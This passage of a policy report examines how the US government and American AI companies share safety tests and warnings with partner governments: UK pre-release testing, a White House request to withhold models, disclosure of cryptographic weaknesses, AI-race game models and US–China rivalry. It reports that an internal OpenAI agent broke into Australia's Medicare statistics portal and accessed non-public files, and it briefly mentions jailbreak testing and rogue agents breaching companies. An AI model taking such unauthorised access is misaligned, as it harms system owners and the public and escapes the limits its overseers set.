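A test begins when a developer gives the institute's staff access to a nearly finished model, usually days or weeks before launch. Sometimes the developer also supplies a version with its safeguards switched off, so the testers can see how much the model could help someone who got past them. To measure what the model can do, the staff give it hacking puzzles with known answers, run it as an agent inside a simulated company network, and ask specialists in biology and chemistry to judge its advice. They also attack the safeguards and tell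 the developer how each jailbreak works. The developer decides what to fix and whether to launch. No British law requires any of this, and the institute cannot stop a release.

Government testing of AI models has helped both companies and outsiders. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year their institutes had jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025 OpenAI credited the British testers with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In April 2026 the British institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Any government could use that finding to consider the danger to its own networks without access to the model. But the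 institute publishes only part of what it learns. It gives the details of a jailbreak to the developer, while other governments, such as Poland's or Kenya's, see the summary.

### The September request and its reversal

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the White House's cybersecurity policy. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said Washington had applied this policy to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

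Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, a successor to the restricted model in the June suspension, and announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. It is unclear whether OpenAI held anything back.

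Most of this comes from press reports with unnamed sources, though these include officials on both sides. A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and both companies declined to comment. The firmest evidence is Anthropic's announcement, which establishes that only American organisations had Mythos 5.1 but not who decided that.

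The American reason has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws will produce a list of ways to break into American hospitals and ministries, and every extra institution that holds the list gives spies another place to steal it from. The US government also had its own tests to run under Executive Order 14409, and it had reason to be cautious because rogue agents had breached several companies that summer, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

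British and American networks run much of the same software, so a policy of securing American systems first leaves British ones exposed for longer. American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 while the British testers waited, so Britain was apparently waiting for more than an American test to finish. The official described a standing policy, but in the spring UK AISI probed Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched, although the Americans may have seen them first. Shutting the institute out hurts the United States too, because the repairs that British testers prompted in earlier models also protected American users.

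The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The rest of the British response was mostly private. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). There is less evidence for the reversal than for the request, because the report comes from one newspaper, and Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Neither Butcher nor Reuters reports whether the institute has since examined Mythos 5.1.

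If the Telegraph is right, the episode counts partly in Washington's favour. Officials changed their minds within 17 days of the first report, and no account mentions a concession in return. Britain had not given way on regulation either. Burnham, the prime minister, had just promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, and Narayan was about to give a speech arguing that AI companies could not go on regulating themselves. However, Britain regained access through a minister's contacts, and no published rule would prevent a second request. A government without a large testing institute or close ties to the White House would have been in a weaker position to argue.

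### The Medicare breach

The first known case of an American AI agent breaking into an Australian government system is better evidence of how a company warns partner governments than of how Washington does. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June 2026 it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the Australian government's disclosure that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

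In November, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, so the delay is unusually easy to measure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
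| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI can explain the first 54 days of delay, because its staff found the incident only by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This suggests that nobody was watching the agent closely when it acted. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company knew it had broken into a foreign government's server and did not tell the owner. It eventually wrote to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. The Australian government added nine more days, since the agency's staff took a day and a half to notice the message and several more days to tell senior officials.

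The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept a way back in, and it offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. But a hostile intruder could have used the same flaw throughout those 83 days. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. His government has since set up a taskforce and intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

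The US government is partly responsible, but indirectly. In October 2026 Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A report to the US government would have helped the Australian government only if an American official had passed it on, or if the company had told both governments at the same time.

### Who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses

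Banks, hospitals and governments rely on cryptography to keep data secret and prove that messages are genuine. Much of it works because certain mathematical problems take computers far too long to solve. A fast way to solve one of them would affect every country at once, so the order in which governments hear about it is a good test of how Washington ranks its partners.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had found such weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. In the statement, they mention no other government. They are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a head start US agencies had.

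Three days earlier, on 2 December, the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not name the companies or the discoveries, as Robinson notes in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* (2026). They said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. These methods, designed to resist future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

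Britain knew more about the discovery than the public did. On 3 December, the day after the American notice, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that it was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he declined to name the algorithms and referred questions about the discoverer to the NSA. Whitehouse gave no date for the briefing, so he may have known for hours or for months.

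The record for other partners is even weaker. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, urged companies and public bodies on 3 December to switch quickly to quantum-safe methods, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns and that German officials did not rule out shorter deadlines. Both reactions followed the American announcement, and neither shows whether Washington had briefed Berlin or Brussels beforehand.

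Secrecy was reasonable because naming the algorithm would have shown attackers where to look. Anthropic had also published earlier findings when the danger was smaller. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher, but neither attack threatened any system in use. The main remedy in December was also public, so Kenyan and British banks could read the same advice to change their cryptography.

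The bank could not learn which of its systems to change first, which matters because replacing cryptography across a large organisation takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The NCSC, which had heard at least something through classified channels, kept its deadline of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse insisted that the dates were not optional. The British may have seen enough to be reassured, or too little to change the plan. Either way, a government that has not been briefed has to guess which timetable to follow.

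The public explanation was also muddled. Anthropic had published research on 30 November about a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards, and Whitehouse had to explain that the two findings were unrelated. *The world is not ending* (Caputo et al., 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the administration and the companies coordinated their statements. Partners depended on that coordination for information, but it served American decisions about timing.

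### Summits and the network of institutes

The United States has also pulled back from international cooperation on AI safety, though less than its officials have suggested in speeches. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of a network of national AI institutes and became the network's first chair. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Staff from several institutes tested the same model and compared results, which helps smaller countries learn methods they could not develop alone. The network cannot require anyone to share unreleased models or accident reports.

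Three months later, at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused, and Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text too weak on national security. Partners lost little information through the US refusal, since the signatories had not promised to exchange test results.

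The change at home mattered more in practice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Its tasks still include voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it must also examine rival countries' models and guard American companies against what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation. A partner government that wants a test result to regulate an American developer therefore has to ask an agency whose job includes opposing such regulation. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator.

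The United States did sign the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China and more than 80 other governments and organisations. The commitments were voluntary, which made signing easy. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

Washington has been more forthcoming in small groups that share intelligence. In June 2026, the same month Washington cut off the other members' access to Anthropic's newest models, the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their advice that boards should check whether their defences would work during a real incident. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed in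 July. Countries outside these groups can warn one another, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. But they can share only what they know, and the earliest information about American models is held in the United States.

### Scoring shared safety information

The table scores the US government and American companies separately.

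| Episode | US government | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| British pre-release testing before September 2026 | Pass: it tested some models jointly | Pass: developers took part voluntarily |
| The September request | Failed, then reportedly reversed | Failed for Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic); unclear (OpenAI) |
| The Medicare breach | Not directly tested | Failed: 83 days before OpenAI's first email |
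| The cryptographic weaknesses | Partial: a classified briefing for Britain and public advice for everyone | Partial: a prompt report to Washington, with no other government mentioned |
| Joint warnings about Kimi K3 and AI cyberattacks | Pass, at little cost | Not tested |

The US government does a partial job of sharing safety tests and warnings with Britain and a weak one with most other partners. It readily shares findings about Chinese models and general dangers, but it wants to be the first to know what an unreleased American model can do and to decide who is told next. British testers have come closest to overcoming that preference, but they too lost access to a model at Washington's request.

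The companies have a mixed record, and Washington shares the blame for part of it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, reportedly at the US government's request, so a British complaint to Anthropic would probably have achieved nothing. As far as the published documents show, OpenAI's long silence towards Canberra was its own choice. Australia could fix that with a law requiring companies to notify the owner of a breached system within a few days. OpenAI would have to comply as a condition of doing business in Australia, even if Washington objected.

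These scores are less certain than those for continuity because briefings to partner governments can be secret. The US government may have told Japan or Germany about the cryptographic weaknesses months ago, in which case it deserves a higher score. Japanese and German officials can settle this by checking when their own agencies first learned of the weaknesses.

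## How competition with China changes American incentives

China figures in most American decisions about access to AI. The United States limits chip exports to slow down Chinese developers and created Pax Silica to move supply chains away from China. Suspected Chinese ties also helped to start the dispute over Mythos. This rivalry could push Washington to look after its partners because it needs friends, or to guard its secrets, demand loyalty and act hastily.

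### Partners as customers, suppliers and hosts

Foreign customers matter because a frontier model costs a great deal before it earns anything. A customer who moves to a Chinese supplier helps fund the next Chinese model instead of the next American one. The move can also be hard to reverse. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that China could one day export AI infrastructure on a large scale and lock other countries into Chinese technology.

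Mineral suppliers matter to the United States because China has a near-monopoly on several critical minerals and used it to retaliate in the tariff war of 2025. Mines in Australia or Kazakhstan reduce that leverage. The United States also values countries that can host data centres, which need land and electricity that the Gulf states can provide faster than many American towns.

The argument assumes that a partner could go elsewhere or supplies something Washington needs, and that American officials expect to lose something by cutting it off. China has been offering an alternative. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). The reversal of the Diffusion Rule also supports the argument, since it followed protests from partners and American industry.

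The June 2026 suspension counts against the argument that cutting off allies would drive them away. Europeans protested, but the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration while the order was still in force. An official in Washington could reasonably conclude that allies will object to a cutoff but remain partners.

The Cold War suggests that rivalry can make the United States generous and demanding. Between 1948 and 1952 the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion, partly to keep it out of the Soviet sphere. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents repeatedly waived the penalty for allies, because losing an ally such as Britain or Denmark would have done more harm than the shipments. Congress was harsher on companies. In 1988 it punished Toshiba after a subsidiary sold the Soviet Union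 machines that helped make quieter submarine propellers. If AI follows this pattern, allied companies with Chinese customers face a greater risk of American penalties than allied governments do.

### Secrecy, loyalty and speed

The opposite argument starts from the risk that a rival will steal American AI. In a White House memo in the spring of 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anyone with an account can attempt it, so selling to any foreign customer risks a leak. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public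 debate about the risks harder.

Secrecy leads American officials to demand loyalty from partners and judge them by whom else they deal with, because a partner that buys from both countries could unintentionally pass American technology to China. This reasoning depends on whether partners do leak technology and whether officials can tell which ones. Those assumptions are more plausible for chips, which smugglers have moved in large numbers through third countries, than for allied testing bodies such as UK AISI, where no comparable leak has come to light.

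Speed is the most dangerous of the three because it harms countries that aren't competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Theorists have tried to work out mathematically whether a lead allows developers to be cautious or a race makes them abandon caution.

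### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to model an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

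When a team wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0, whoever caused it. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. How safe can the leader afford to be? The answer comes from looking at the second team's choice:

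1. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team expects s × (1 − e).
2. If it wants to overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and expects about s − D.
3. It therefore stays behind as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − D. Rearranging gives s × e ≤ D, or s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because a win that ends in disaster is worth nothing to it. It therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

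With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The second team then has no reason to race, because its expected value is the same whether it stays behind (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3). If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the second team would expect 0.36 from staying behind and 0.40 from overtaking, so it would cut its precautions to win. With the same lead but an enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

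| Leader's advantage (D) | Safety when e = 0.4 | Safety when e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Halving the lead halves the leader's safety, unless the lead was already more than large enough for complete safety. This formalizes a common argument in Washington that the United States can be careful only while it is comfortably ahead. The columns show that lower enmity does as much for safety as a bigger lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology or merging projects.

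In the model, adding competitors raises the risk of disaster. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams at full enmity (e = 1) and 83% with five. At an enmity of 0.4, the chances are 35% and 60%. These figures describe a hypothetical race and are not forecasts, but the added risk matters to a partner considering financing another competitor.

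Another result of the model seems to favour secrecy. If two bitter rivals know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%, because neither can see that the other is close behind. This is not a good argument against sharing safety information with partners, because the dangerous knowledge in the model is who is ahead, and telling a Polish power company about a flaw in its software doesn't reveal that. Armstrong and his co-authors add that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

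### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include partners or their choices, although they would suffer in a disaster and might share in a success. It also assumes a single race with one prize, whereas companies release AI models every few months, and a company that causes an accident can lose customers or face new laws. In the model, precautions are only a disadvantage, but a hospital may pay more for an AI system it can trust.

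The teams in the model represent developers, not countries. According to Epoch AI, every AI model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so the leading company's nearest rival is probably another American company. The same reasoning can be extended to rivals with different levels of enmity. A developer that leads a Chinese competitor by 0.2, with an enmity of 0.4, can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If it also leads an American competitor by only 0.02, with a much milder enmity of 0.1, its safety level is limited to 0.2. A large American lead over China would then do little to slow developers down. Partners should be wary of the claim that American firms will take more care once China has fallen further behind.

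Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, safe development is slower and more costly, and a developer that skips precautions more often is more likely to suffer a setback itself. This gives even a selfish developer some reason to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. The promise makes losing less bad, which has a similar effect to lowering e.

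Secrecy looks worse in a long race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Endless racing is sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to pace themselves. This is the opposite of the earlier result, presumably because a firm will hold back over many rounds only while it can see that its rival is holding back too. AI development is more like a long race than a single dash, so independent testing of both countries' models probably helps.

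The same paper identifies three reasons for racing: impatience for the benefits, the fact that a disaster would mostly harm other people, and competition for the prize. Only the competition depends on having a rival. A company without a Chinese competitor would still be impatient, and others, including people in partner countries, would still bear most of the damage from an accident. Diplomacy with China can therefore remove only part of the danger partners face.

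There is less evidence from people playing such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitude to risk alone did not explain the results. Company managers may behave differently because, unlike the participants, they have lawyers, investors and reputations to consider. Still, the finding gives partners a reason to want the more careful developer in front, and to worry about how American firms would behave if they lost the lead.

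Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the idea that racing to stay ahead makes AI safer. They borrow a simple model in which AI is safe as long as a developer's ability to control its systems stays ahead of their power. Racing shortens the time developers spend at each level of power, so researchers learn less about safety before the next level arrives. On this view, a lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. The rivalry itself doesn't push a company to do that, because its competitors would gain on it in the meantime.

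### The pressure to choose a side

In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which promotes China's open-weight technology as a challenge to American influence. A month later Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, described a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of June's AI opportunity statement. The draft urged them to "choose deliberately" and said that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It did not mention China, but a US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

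The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on leaked documents. The draft is therefore good evidence of what some officials wanted in August, but it does not show that any government received an ultimatum.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, which alarmed Washington. Its case also shows how the two arguments about rivalry can conflict. The United States had welcomed Kazakhstan to Pax Silica in June as its first member in Central Asia and praised its reserves of critical minerals. Expelling it would enforce loyalty but lose a supplier, and might push those minerals towards China. If Washington lets Kazakhstan stay, other countries will learn that a partner with something valuable can belong to both groups, though Kenya or Portugal could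 not safely assume they would be treated the same way.

A member expelled from Pax Silica would formally lose little, because the coalition never guaranteed access to anything. The larger risk is that officials who decide on chip licences or draw up lists of trusted users may informally treat its absence as a warning sign, and the country would have no way of knowing that they had.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 puts more concrete pressure on partners. Chinese companies had been getting computing power by renting American chips in data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is the processing power of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*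 (2026) explains that the requirement also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips. The rule therefore gives the US government influence over which customers a data centre operator in a country such as Malaysia can serve.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what officials call a higher than normal risk of diversion. The worry has a basis, since American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). But Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and on 15 November, the day before the Commerce Department filed the rule, it signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

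Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licences for those five countries, as long as their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. Rivalry with China has made Singapore more valuable to the United States as a site for American data centres than as an owner of data centres. Commerce also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

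Washington gave somewhat better notice than it did in June. It published the rule's text, invited comments until 19 January 2027 and gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. But the main requirements took effect three days after the filing, before anyone could comment. In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) repeated that the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. This is unusual, and it creates a practical problem for partners, who had built their contacts in the department that grants the licences.

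### What Washington sells to Beijing

Some partners fear that, instead of forcing them to choose sides, Washington will settle with China at their expense. Chip sales are the best test of this. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one step below its best. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on 13 January, with licences decided case by case. The next day Trump ordered a 25% tariff on such chips. They must pass through an American laboratory for testing on the way to China, so the tariff gives the US government a quarter of the proceeds.

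The rule caps sales to China at half the number of each chip that American customers have bought. CNAS, a think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that this would let China buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, while Chinese factories are expected to produce the equivalent of 390,000 in 2026. The figures depend on rough estimates of past sales. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and that the money pays for American research.

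Partners complain more specifically that the rule protects only American customers. An exporter must certify that its Chinese orders will not delay American ones, but it need not do the same for anyone else's. In this case American policy ranked partners below American buyers and, in effect, level with China. Supply was already short, so a chip made for China could take memory and packaging needed for a chip made for a partner. TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand, and SK Hynix, the Korean company with roughly 60% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had sold out for 2026.

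The harm seems to have been small in practice, but not because of American policy. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, although the H200 was still the best chip that Chinese companies could license. American rules would not have protected the Osaka order if Beijing had chosen to buy.

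Taiwan has a stronger reason to worry. Trump said that arms sales to the island could be "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September the White House was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Other officials insisted that the policy had not changed, and Heritage, a conservative think tank sympathetic to the administration, expected no major shift. But Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, so the delay suggests that even a supplier this important is not guaranteed reliable treatment.

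### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in the seven months before December 2026 and discussed AI each time. In May, in Beijing, they agreed to improve communication about AI risks. In September, in Washington, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Kratsios warned at the time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

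Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for safety. BigGo Finance is a less established outlet, and the phrase commits nobody until officials define it in writing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the wider summit to oppose global regulation.

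Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen without resolving their disputes over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with a hug at the airport, alongside new friction over American restrictions. The remote access rule took effect the same day. Postponing it would have been an obvious step if Trump had been ready to trade technology controls for Chinese goodwill. He could still make that trade at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, since the tariff truce with China expires on 10 January.

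Partners gain from most of this. Keeping a person in the loop on Chinese and American missile launches also protects Japan and the Philippines, and the race model suggests that anything that lowers enmity between the leaders makes both more careful. But partners took no part in the talks. Australia waited 83 days to learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal, and an incident channel would have helped it more than a summit communiqué.

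### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they use different units. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, and CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind. The lead can look tiny when measured as a percentage of a test score. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, the gap fell to 6% in June 2026, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, though China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in reporting a small gap.

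American firms then seem to have pulled ahead again in the autumn. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, and blamed export controls, China's still-developing chips and an American crackdown on distillation. In early December, Artificial Analysis measured a gap of 11 to 12 points.

Seven to nine months is therefore a fair estimate for general ability, but Chinese models are sometimes closer in cyber skills, the field that worries Washington most. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found its cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was also at the top of a coding ranking by June. In July, British and American testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest American models, but UK AISI later judged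 its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable to Mythos 5. The June 2026 suspension had kept Mythos 5 from foreigners, and the Chinese equivalent was available within about five months.

Comparisons of released models also leave out those that companies withhold. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only selected American organisations had access to it, so the United States' overall lead may be longer than its lead in models that a Portuguese hospital can buy.

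### Openness or restriction as the gap shrinks

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American policy in July as at a crossroads. As the American lead shrinks, refusing a partner access to American models becomes less useful. If a bank in Jakarta can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good, an American refusal protects nothing and loses a customer. The controls on Fable 5 were hard to defend for this reason, since Anthropic could argue that weaker models found the same flaws.

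Protecting the American lead over China matters more as the lead shrinks. A stolen model or a smuggled shipment of chips does little harm to American firms that are two years ahead, but it could erase a five-month lead. A narrower lead therefore gives officials more reason to restrict foreign accounts, inspect data centres and withhold the newest models, and it gives developers more reason to hurry.

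Which of these effects is stronger depends on the product. In 2026, Washington was generally most generous with technology a step behind its own best, such as the H200, which it let Nvidia sell even to China, and older hosted models, which kept working for foreigners throughout June. It was most restrictive with the strongest models, such as Mythos. A partner can therefore expect fairly steady access to models a few months behind the best, and much less certain access to the best. The record is short, and the five countries in the November rule are an exception, because officials were guarding against resale rather than against the buyers themselves.

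The pattern also depends on what Beijing does. Chinese officials have been considering limits on foreign access to some of their leading models, according to TechCentral. If they impose those limits, the bank in Jakarta will have fewer alternatives, and American officials will have one less reason to keep it as a customer.

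## What responsible development by the leading state requires, and how far the United States meets it

American AI models can harm people in other countries, who cannot vote American officials out of office. People abroad therefore need safeguards that protect them even when those officials are not considering their interests. The most important are independent checks on dangerous models, a published legal process for restricting them, incident reports that reach the countries affected, secure storage of model weights (the trained parameters), limits on military and surveillance use, and consultation with partners. American practice is often better than American law on these points, but companies can end voluntary practices at any time.

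### Independent checks on dangerous models

A developer that tests its own model loses money whenever it finds a reason to delay the release. A Brazilian bank exposed to that model cannot inspect it, so the bank needs a check by someone who gains nothing from the launch. The checker must also be independent of officials who want American models to win, because they are as tempted as the company to overlook problems.

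No federal law requires such a check. The administration relies on the voluntary 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 and on agreements that give CAISI, the government's testing centre, early access to models. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed these agreements in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

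CAISI's independence has since weakened. Days after it announced the May agreements, its staff were told without explanation to take down the web page, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. A partner that reads a reassuring summary from CAISI can no longer be sure that the White House did not influence it, though officials may only want test results quickly so they can act on a dangerous model.

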